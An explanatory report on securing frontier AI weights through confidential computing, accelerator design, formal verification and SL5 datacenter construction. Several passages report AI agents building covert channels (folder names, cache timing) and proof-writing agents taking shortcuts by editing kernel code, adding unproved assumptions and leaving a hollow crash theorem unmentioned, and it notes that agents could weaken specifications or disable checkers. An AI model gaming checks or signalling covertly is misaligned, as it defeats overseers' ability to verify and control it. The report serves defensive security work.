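The host processor and the accelerator are separate chips, so protecting one does not automatically protect the other. In the strongest arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the host passes along data it cannot read. In another, a TEE on the host processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so both chips have to be secure.

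Some accelerators have no TEE of their own. The host's hardware can reserve such an accelerator for the processor's TEE, but the weights still cross the link between the two chips unencrypted. The paper calls this approach "not airtight".

It leaves out the links between accelerators, although a large model needs many accelerators working together. Jain and colleagues report that Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts its fast NVLink connections within a protected group of chips, which can be at most one rack of its Vera Rubin system. Traffic between racks usually travels over other networks, which this protection does not cover. A single machine without confidential computing also breaks the guarantee for the whole model.

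Confidential computing also slows responses, by roughly 10 to 20 percent in the studies that Jain and colleagues cite. They believe most inference runs without it for this reason.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to withstand a compromised host, tapped links and attacks on the hardware itself. They find that commercial chips fall short in three ways.

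Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a TEE in the host processor both to isolate memory and to check which code may run. A flaw in that TEE could expose the accelerator as well, so the two do not count as independent layers. Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator would control its own memory, shutting the host out before decrypting anything and encrypting its results before letting the host back in. Each chip would also carry a secret identity key from the factory to prove to other accelerators that it is genuine without relying on the host.

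Makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, but researchers have shown that such attacks can recover a model. Jain and colleagues describe one, Hermes, in which a device on the link between processor and accelerator records the traffic, and the attacker uses it to reconstruct the model without error. Encrypting the link would counter this attack but would not stop someone from reading the accelerator's memory directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold boot attacks, which recover data from memory chips after a restart or loss of power, among the risks a lab takes on when it relies on a TEE.

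Such an exclusion means the maker does not promise a fix for a demonstrated physical attack. RAND, by contrast, wants TEEs at SL4 and SL5 to include physical protection. The SL5 draft extends tamper protection to the computing cores and memory because the weights are unencrypted in both. It also suggests that a chip might erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. Until such chips exist, guards and locked rooms have to keep attackers away from the hardware.

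The third shortcoming is that operations that are harmless separately can leak data in combination. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a table of weights W by a list of numbers x, and the host may choose x and collect the result, Wx. If x has a 1 in its first position and zeros everywhere else, the result is the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the next position gives the next column, so a host could copy a table with 10,000 columns in 10,000 steps. Checking signatures would not prevent this, because the accelerator runs only approved code throughout.

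### Two ways to stop harmful combinations

Thiergart and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the host processor out of the trusted computing base, so security no longer depends on the host. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, checks that tasks run in an approved order. In the example above, the host could not stop the model after one multiplication and collect the result, because the approved order continues to the final answer. But the design changes the firmware, and accelerators of the kind the draft requires would accept only firmware that the maker has signed. An outside firm therefore could not install the change without the maker.

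The alternative uses fused kernels. A kernel here is a program that runs on the accelerator, and fusing combines many small operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never reach the host. The lab would permit only fused kernels verified not to leak weights, alone or in combination. It could do this without the chip maker, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the lab's software more complicated.

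Fused kernels solve less than Ascend-CC does. They still need a check that stops the host from loading an unapproved kernel, and on Blackwell that check relies on the host's own TEE. Fused kernels would also be awkward for interpretability researchers, who need the intermediate values and might need another verified kernel for each new kind of measurement. The draft lists as an open question whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

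Time is short for the remedies that need new hardware. Security features take years to develop, and chipmakers have to include them before sending a design to the factory. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available by then.

### Scrambling the layout of memory

CloakLM, which three Georgia Tech researchers published in June 2026, makes a stolen copy of an accelerator's memory harder to use. The programs that run models normally store each layer's weights in one continuous block, roughly in the order the model uses them, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can often work out where each layer begins and ends.

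CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their weights across the accelerator's memory in 2-megabyte blocks. It can scatter them again while the model runs. The model still works because the accelerator keeps a table of where each block is. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the link between processor and accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

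Jain and colleagues tested this with open-weight Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also simulated the Hermes attack in software, since they did not have the recording hardware. CloakLM lowered the accuracy of their reconstructed copy of a small classifier from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing between its two categories.

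The overhead is small:

| Part of CloakLM | Cost |
|---|---|
| Random order of layers | Negligible |
| Dummy traffic while the model loads | 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model, 36 seconds for the 30-billion one |
| Scattering the blocks | About 1.5 seconds per accelerator each time |
| Normal running between scatterings | No measurable slowdown |

Scattering the blocks again once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps had little effect on overall speed.

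The security result is less convincing than the speed result. The simulated thief tried one arrangement of blocks after another, which was bound to fail because even 64 megabytes consists of 32 blocks, with about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders. But each block still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights, mostly in their original order, and a better attacker might use these to work out how the blocks fit together. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They accept that determined attackers may eventually get around CloakLM, which is meant to make theft more expensive rather than to keep the weights secret.

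The dummy traffic offers only modest protection. It increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would make little difference to a thief with lasting access.

CloakLM also assumes that the host is trustworthy, since anyone who controls the host can read the table of block locations. It may be useful to a lab that rents accelerators in someone else's datacenter and worries about other tenants or tapped links. It would not stop an intruder or a model that had taken over the host. Confidential computing can help in that case, and a lab could use both.

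### What the 2026 cryptographic findings change

All these designs rely on encryption, and in 2026 AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography. The effect on stored weights depends on which kind of cryptography is weak. A lab would normally encrypt the weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used. Public-key methods protect the data key on its way to the TEE and produce the signatures on attestations and firmware.

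AES remains secure as far as published research shows. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found on a version of AES-128 weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It does not break the full cipher, and it is impractical even against the weakened version because the victim would have to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 inputs chosen by the attacker.

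The later findings are more serious but much less specific. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, the companies did not name an algorithm or mention stored data or model weights. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses.

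Those standards mainly replace public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, although the companies have not confirmed this. If so, they would not affect the encryption of the weights on disk, but they might expose the data key during delivery. A thief could copy the encrypted weights, record the messages that carry the key and keep both until someone can decrypt the messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned of such "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks in 2025. The National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

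Changing encryption keys after a theft does not protect the stolen copy, so labs should also guard encrypted weights against copying, even though the confidential inference design allows less secure storage for them. The danger shrinks if decrypting the stolen copy takes many years.

Labs may have to change their cryptography again after adopting the post-quantum standards. On November 30, Anthropic published a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that the approach poses no practical threat, but that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommends combining several systems. A lab could do this by protecting the data key with two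 unrelated methods, so that a thief would have to break both.

Software can switch to quantum-resistant cryptography fairly quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Chips are harder to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and circuits on which a chip's other checks depend. These may be impossible to update after purchase. An attacker who could forge a maker's signature could install firmware that switches off memory isolation and falsifies attestations. The NSA's advice is for national security systems, but a lab that expects to use its accelerators for several years has the same reason to ask for these features before buying.

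### What an outside firm can build

| Work | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| Key service and approval rules | Any large file in place of the weights |
| Program that loads and runs the model in a TEE | An open-weight model and rented servers that support TEEs |
| Reproducible builds and attestation checks | No model |
| Memory scrambling | An open-weight model |
| Fused kernels | An open-weight model for development, and the lab's architecture for the final version |
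| Tests of a new accelerator's protections | Random numbers in place of weights, and sample chips |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls, encrypted links, tamper protection and new firmware | The chip maker |

Pattern Labs' work with Anthropic belongs mostly in the first three rows. None of it requires frontier model access, but a lab can still provide information that an open-weight model cannot, about how the lab's servers load models, who administers its cloud accounts and which unencrypted copies exist elsewhere. Without that information, a firm could build a sound TEE and still leave the weights exposed in a backup.

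Fused kernels come closest to requiring access to the model. A kernel has to match the sequence of calculations in the model it runs, so one built for Llama may not suit a lab's secret architecture. The lab could have its own engineers adapt the firm's work, or it could disclose the architecture without the weights, though it wants to protect the architecture too.

Outside firms can also help labs and regulators verify a datacenter's protections. In the May 2025 talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed extending attestation from individual chips to an entire datacenter, so that a lab could prove to a regulator at any moment that it was meeting its security requirements. Much of the technology exists, but in separate pieces without common standards. Governments need a precise definition of datacenter attestation before they can require it, and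 writing one doesn't take access to a frontier model.

An outside firm has much less influence over the accelerators. It can specify the features and write tests for them, for example to check that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting these requirements in labs' purchase contracts for accelerators. That gives the labs, as the makers' customers, the best chance of getting the features built.

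## Proving that isolation holds

Most of the barriers described so far work only if their software has no flaw that an attacker can exploit. Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. With formal verification, engineers write a specification of how a system must behave, then produce a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

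### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but the program might still pass the data to the program's owner. It could write the data to a file, send a message or encode a few bits in the customer's bill. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read the data from changes in speed.

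One remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program. Lampson called this impractical, because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can carry a signal. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

Engineers divide covert channels into storage channels, in which a program changes something that another program can read, and timing channels, in which it changes how long another program's work takes. OpenAI's agents found both kinds in 2026, when they wrote messages in folder names and later signalled through a processor's memory cache.

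### Noninterference and one shared file

Noninterference is a single condition that rules out every channel from one program to another. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, defines one part of a system as not interfering with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later sees. The condition applies in one direction at a time, so a policy can let data flow into a sandbox while forbidding any flow out.

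Suppose process A knows a secret bit that process B must not learn. They share one file, which B may write and A may only read. Lampson showed that A can still leak the bit to B on systems that refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it.

| Step | The secret is 0 | The secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | Leaves the file closed | Opens the file for reading |
| B tries to open the file for writing | Succeeds | Gets an error |
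| B tries the same after Lampson's repair | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two columns describe runs that differ only in the secret. B gets a different result in each, so noninterference fails, even though both processes obeyed the rules on reading and writing. Lampson's fix lets A continue with a private copy of the file when B asks to write, so B succeeds in both runs.

s ~ t means that B cannot tell state s of the system from state t. Noninterference holds if, whenever s ~ t, the states sₙ and tₙ reached after n steps also satisfy sₙ ~ tₙ, for every n. If each single step keeps indistinguishable states indistinguishable, any sequence of steps does too, so the proof only has to cover each kind of step rather than every possible run.

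Copying the file takes time, so B's request may take slightly longer when the secret is 1. The repaired system passes if the definition of what B can see excludes timing, but may fail if it includes timing. How much this matters depends on the secret's size. A channel that leaks 1,000 bits per second would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, but would need about 250 years to leak 1 terabyte of weights.

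### seL4 and verified hypervisors

The best-known proofs of this kind are for seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel reduced to a few basic services such as memory management and messages between programs. In the paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code in 2013. They showed that software cannot learn the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from it. This holds even if all the software other than the kernel is malicious after startup, was written by people who know the kernel's code, and tries any sequence of instructions or kernel calls. A partition can hold a whole copy of Linux, so an agent inside could keep its usual tools.

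The noninterference proof built on two earlier ones. The first, showing that the C code matches its specification, took about 25 person-years. The second, showing that programs cannot change data without permission, took 10 person-months. Proving noninterference took another 51 person-months and 27,756 lines of proof, bringing the total to about 30 person-years. The later proofs took less work because the researchers could reason about the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and rely on the first proof to extend the results to the code.

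The work also uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own reference could find out whether another partition still had one, much as B learned whether A had the file open. The researchers closed this leak by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete.

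However, the 2013 result covers only a machine with a single processor, a fixed schedule, fixed channels between partitions and no devices that access memory directly. A server that runs a frontier model has many processor cores and accelerators that depend on direct memory access. The result better fits a small gateway at the edge of a network.

The seL4 proofs also assume that some parts of the system are correct. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, the handling of caches, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code. Some versions of seL4 no longer require trust in the compiler, because a separate tool checks its output.

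The developers of seL4 report no functional defects in its verified code since they finished the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the multicore version and the support for virtual machines on x64 processors. These reports are their own, but the contrast within one project is strong evidence that the proofs reduced defects.

A microVM depends on a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Researchers have verified some hypervisors (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*), and *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) cites CertiKOS, a verified kernel that handles concurrent tasks. But each proof covers particular code in a particular configuration, so an operator gets the guarantee only by running that version. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* proposes a more modest check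 for AI sandboxes, using an automatic solver to look for certain arithmetic errors in the code.

### Whether proof holds against stronger attackers

Supporters of formal verification can argue that proof is the only defence that does not weaken as attackers become more capable. The seL4 proof covers every sequence of kernel calls, including ones that no human would think of, so an expert hacker who stays within the proof's assumptions does no better than a novice. An outside firm could therefore show how strong a verified component is without testing it against a frontier model.

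But attackers do not have to stay within the proof's assumptions, and they can look for harm that the specification does not forbid. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 proofs, warns that a proof establishes exactly what its writers stated, which may not be what they wanted. For example, a flawless kernel would have correctly delivered the requests that OpenAI's agents sent to the package service in July 2026.

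Hardware can also behave differently from the model used in the proof. The seL4 proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, so they don't cover the physical attacks that can extract weights from chips. The hardware model can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official model of RISC-V, a family of processor designs, that let one processor core restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn.

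Timing channels are the hardest gap to close. The seL4 proof does not cover them, and Murray and colleagues argue that on ordinary modern hardware an operator can only reduce how fast they leak. Clearing the caches whenever the processor switches partitions helps, but slows the machine. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner had already concluded in a 1975 paper that storage channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the channels based on system load would slow the system unreasonably. Frontier models can discover this kind of gap, as OpenAI's attacking agents did when they found the cache signal.

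The argument therefore holds for the verified component but not for the whole system, because better attackers will target the proof's assumptions. Verification still helps the defender considerably, because they can focus testing on those few assumptions instead of the entire code.

### Which layers are ready, and what holds adoption back

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a June 2026 RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Existing proofs suggest that these methods suit some layers better than others. The best candidates for formal verification are small components with stable, simple rules, such as kernels, cryptographic protocols and network gateways.

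*AI Security Priorities* suggests proving that a machine or agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data. This is an attractive target because the specification can be as short as "the total sent in any 24-hour period must not exceed the cap." The agenda also proposes proofs that logs are complete and that agents sharing a machine can exchange information only at a limited rate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using verified protocols between the separate parts of a datacenter.

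The software that serves a large model to many customers is harder to verify, because it involves accelerators, many simultaneous users and frequent changes. Keystone, a project with researchers from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, has started working toward such software with machine-checked guarantees (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). One danger the project aims to address is a failure of isolation between customers whose requests share a chip.

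Cost has been the main obstacle to wider use, but there are others. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, blames a history of over-promising, tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and researchers who stay in the lab instead of supporting customers. A panel at the same event describes a deadlock in which regulators won't require verification until the tools mature, and nobody invests in the tools because there is no market until regulators do.

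A European standard may ease that deadlock. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reports that the drafters of a standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as evidence of correct function, integrity and confidentiality. Before this change, the makers of a verified product would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that scans source code for memory errors. The standard is not yet final. It supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027.

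### Proofs written by AI

AI is quickly reducing the labor needed to prove isolation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system that was not designed with verification in mind. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for each line of the kernel, and the agents wrote most of it. The project took 102 days, or about seven person-months if both worked on it every day.

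| | seL4 in 2013 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,830 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Effort | About 30 person-years | 102 days, two authors with AI agents |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Covered |
| Several processor cores | Not covered | Covered |
| Devices with direct memory access | Excluded | Covered for the disk |
| Noninterference | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |

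The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it is, because the xv6 proof omits noninterference and the researchers had decades of earlier work to build on. The proof does show that no user program can corrupt the kernel, which is the kind of guarantee a sandbox needs. The work uncovered 10 bugs in the kernel, one of which could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

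Proofs also become easier to maintain. Any change to the kernel's source code alters the compiled program that the proof describes, so without repairs, a proof of frequently updated software would soon apply only to an old version. An agent could repair the proofs within several hours.

Experts still had to do much of the thinking. The agents were poor at choosing abstractions and at reasoning about concurrent tasks, and the researchers' instructions to them were about three times as long as the paper. The agents also took shortcuts. When one couldn't prove that a function was correct, it changed the kernel's code on one attempt and added an unproved assumption on another. The researchers caught the assumption because an automatic report listed everything the main theorem relied on. A theorem about recovery after a crash was meaningless because it assumed a fresh disk at every restart. An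 agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that an agent could also weaken a specification until it is trivial, edit the tests, or exploit a bug in the checker. People therefore have to review the specification, even if they never read the proof. The checker should run where the agent cannot alter it. In the *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* project, the safeguards ran under the agents' own account, so an agent could have deliberately disabled them.

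*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software, including encryption and secure network protocols. Supervising them cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than supervising comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, however, the proofs showed only that it would run without certain errors, not that it did the right thing. The automatic prover missed some defects, which the project resolved through ordinary tests and human review.

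*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already stated those theorems, so the system did not have to decide what to prove, the step the xv6 agents struggled with.

### Whether public models are enough

Public models appear to be good enough for an outside firm to do this work. The xv6 project used Claude models that Anthropic sells, with Fable directing the larger tasks and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models writing individual proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who used consumer subscriptions to build a verified system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, in five weeks. That person specialized in formal methods, and the paper does not claim that others could repeat the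 result, so expertise seems to be scarcer than access to models.

Outside firms are already trying this on widely used software. RAND has funded Galois and Math, Inc. to try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the Linux program that encrypts network connections. Galois' *High Voltage* sets a target of days or weeks for work that would normally take person-years. If the attempt fails, the firms plan to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

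A stronger unreleased model might write proofs faster, but the finished proofs would be no more trustworthy, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote them. The UK research agency ARIA, which funds Keystone, likewise says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

A firm that verifies its own gateway or sandbox needs nothing from a lab until it installs the product there. To verify a lab's existing system, the firm needs the source code, the hardware configuration and a precise statement of which information may flow where. Only the lab can decide which flows to permit, and if it permits one by mistake, the system could be proved correct with that route still open.

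## Building a datacenter to Security Level 5 with contractors and governments

Formal proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, so a lab that expects attacks from hostile states also has to control its buildings, staff and suppliers, which take the longest to change. The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. To do that, labs must start the slowest changes years earlier, and the first draft of the SL5 standard concentrates on those changes.

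Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use access that its government has built up over decades.

Contractors can do much of the building and inspection, but every step also needs decisions that only the lab can make, and most steps would benefit from something only a government has. Choosing which threats to defend against comes first because the other steps depend on it. The rest are listed roughly from the longest lead time to the shortest.

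| Step | A contractor can | Only the lab can | Only a government can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the threats | Study possible attacks and losses | Decide which models and secrets need SL5 | Share secret intelligence on attackers |
| Influence chip designs | Write requirements and test samples | Commit to buying the chips | Release its own anti-tamper technology |
| Build the facility | Design, build and shield it | Choose the site and fund it | Give official accreditation |
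| Screen suppliers | Inspect parts and audit factories | Choose suppliers and accept the remaining risk | Open its trusted chip factories to the lab |
| Vet staff | Check backgrounds and conduct interviews | Decide who needs which access | Grant security clearances |
| Lay out the network | Install cables, encryptors and racks | Decide what runs beside the weights | Supply its strongest encryption equipment |
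| Activate SL5 | Rehearse the change and test the result | Give the order and move the weights | Attack the site as a hostile state would |

### Choosing the threats and influencing the chips

How much a lab has to build depends on which threats it is guarding against. A lab concerned only with theft of its weights and encryption keys can follow fewer of the rules for classified buildings than one also guarding against sabotage, theft of algorithmic secrets, or a model acting on its own. For example, soundproofing can keep someone from overhearing a training technique, but it does little to protect weights, which are too large to read aloud.

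Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, recommend identifying the site's goals and the losses it must avoid before considering particular attacks. The lab can then weigh protection against the work the site has to do, for instance when deciding how many people may enter.

Sabotage is the threat most likely to change the plans. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, claimed in a 2025 study that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion datacenter out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the figure. Physical attacks are better documented. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), published by the law firm, reports that in March 2026 drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.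 Shielded walls and vetted staff would not have prevented these strikes.

Only the lab can decide which models and secrets need SL5 protection, but intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to steal them. Nevo wants these agencies to report threats to AI companies regularly and to speed up security clearances for the employees who would read the reports.

Chips come next because makers must add security features before a design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues also want makers to protect chips against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor added at either stage could bypass every other defence. A contractor can specify and test such protection, but the US government has been reluctant to share some of its anti-tamper technology. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release it, and that a public body run laboratories where testers can attack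 AI hardware.

### Building to the rules for classified facilities

The draft standard bases its buildings on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It calls the protected areas Red Zones. Every server and terminal on the SL5 network has to be in one, including terminals in a branch office far from the datacenter. The main requirements are:

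- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and pipes and cables pass through it without leaving gaps. There are no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment prevents outsiders from learning about the computations by measuring electricity use. Engineers call these measures TEMPEST protection.
- People enter through two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following an authorised person.
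- Alarms cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers.
- All equipment uses cables. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden.

Servers that handle protected weights also need shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation, which reduces the power of a radio signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for this second layer: a spy could learn secrets from a server's emissions, and an advanced model might deliberately vary those emissions to send a message.

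Classified rooms are a proven model, but frontier datacenters are much larger and hotter. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana site Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. At 32 processors per cabinet, a site that size would need nearly 15,000 shielded cabinets if every processor handled protected weights. Racks that use more than 100 kilowatts also need liquid cooling, so pipes have to pass through the shielding without weakening it.

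Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether the lab must isolate a Weight Enclave by rack, room or building. They also leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. A contractor needs these answers before pouring concrete. Edouard Harris, a founder of Gladstone, which advises on this work, told TIME that dozens of datacenters might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. He was not reporting a survey of sites, but his warning is a good reason to settle the requirements before construction.

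The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the finished building. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Buyers, insurers and governments seem to have little reason to rely on it alone, since the certifier works for the company that wants to use the building. An outside firm could inspect the building, but it would not have the authority of a government accreditor.

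### Screening suppliers and parts

Thiergart and colleagues apply existing NIST guidance to hardware suppliers. The lab lists its direct suppliers, records what each provides and ranks them by how much damage a compromised product could do. It assesses them continuously and writes its security requirements into their contracts, which also oblige suppliers to impose the same requirements on subcontractors. Before installing critical parts, staff or contractors use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to check for counterfeits and tampering.

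The draft also recommends that labs test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Sampling works well for checking a security feature that every chip should have, because a design fault will appear in all of them, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If an attacker tampers with 10 of 471,000 accelerators, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2 percent chance of including one. X-raying all of them at five minutes each would take ten machines, running day and night, more than five months. A contractor could do that, but the lab would have to include that time in the construction schedule.

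Small components matter as much for security as accelerators. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, explains that this controller works independently of the operating system and can change the software that starts the server. A supplier who plants a backdoor in the controller could regain control of the server even after the lab reinstalls everything else.

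Labs often can't switch to a safer supplier. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), notes that buyers have little leverage because there are few specialised hardware vendors. According to Gladstone's study, China makes most or all of the world's supply of many other critical datacenter parts, and some parts have waiting lists of several years. The SL5 draft calls for other protections where supply-chain diversity isn't possible.

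Governments have more options for securing supply chains. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI datacenters and discourage operators from buying components from China. Nevo suggests a government list of trusted suppliers and a reserve of critical parts. The US also has a Trusted Foundry programme of vetted chip manufacturers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

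### Vetting staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance form | The same form, plus verified interviews with the person and their references |
| Repeat check | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
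| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Close monitoring of work on the most restricted systems |
| Obligations | Nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring | Special rules for handling weights, and restrictions after leaving |

People at the middle levels must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth level must give notice of travel. Engineers at outside firms who develop critical components get a sensitivity level too, so a firm with no access to the model may still have to vet its staff.

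Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. This could become a serious burden, because Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI datacenters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians will need to go in often. Keeping one authorised pair inside around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each. A large site would need many pairs. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but the highest level includes both custodians of the weights and anyone who enters without an escort.

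Read literally, the rule also means that a researcher vetted to the fourth level needs an escort to sit at a terminal, because terminals are in Red Zones. A lab would have to vet most of its researchers to the top level, hire many escorts, or persuade the drafters to treat offices differently from server rooms.

The draft's first open question is whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Thiergart and colleagues believe their five levels are as close as private companies can get to government clearances. However, companies can search only the records that private employers may lawfully use, and an operation with $1 billion could prepare a false history for an agent years in advance. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring meant to make up for weak background checks. Requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights helps, because a spy would then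 need an accomplice.

The alternatives all involve government. A lab could obtain clearances for its staff through a classified contract, receive information from agencies, or ask for new legal powers. Nevo notes that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules provide a precedent for special screening. Clearances would be a problem for labs with many foreign employees, and the draft does not yet include a way to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

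### Laying out the network

Once the building and staff are in place, the lab decides which systems need direct access to the weights. Those systems go in a Weight Enclave, behind the cap on outgoing data. Only tested, signed code may run there, so nobody can write and run code interactively, as researchers normally do to explore a new idea.

Contractors can install most of the network. Any enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone must run through a hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. The ordinary rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. Each link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers, and both must meet the third of four levels in the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can get stronger devices that the National Security Agency has certified as Type 1. The drafters don't yet know whether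 commercial devices are strong enough to stop the attacker they assume.

Two devices in series improve secrecy but make the link less reliable, because traffic stops if either one fails. If each is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, the expected downtime nearly doubles, from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. Adding spare devices would help, but each spare is another device an attacker could target.

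It is also unclear whether any long-distance link can resist a determined state. An attacker would have to defeat both suppliers' devices, but a state with decades of access to equipment makers might manage it. If no link can resist such an attack, researchers might have to move to the datacenter. Labs would also lose the main advantage of training across several sites, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as a way around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. Microsoft already connects datacenters with dedicated fibre for this purpose.

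Training data, prompts and code still have to enter the air-gapped network. The draft also leaves open whether the lab can detect material designed to corrupt its models. People review all or a sample of the items that automated detectors flag, so hostile data that the detectors miss can enter the network without anyone reading it.

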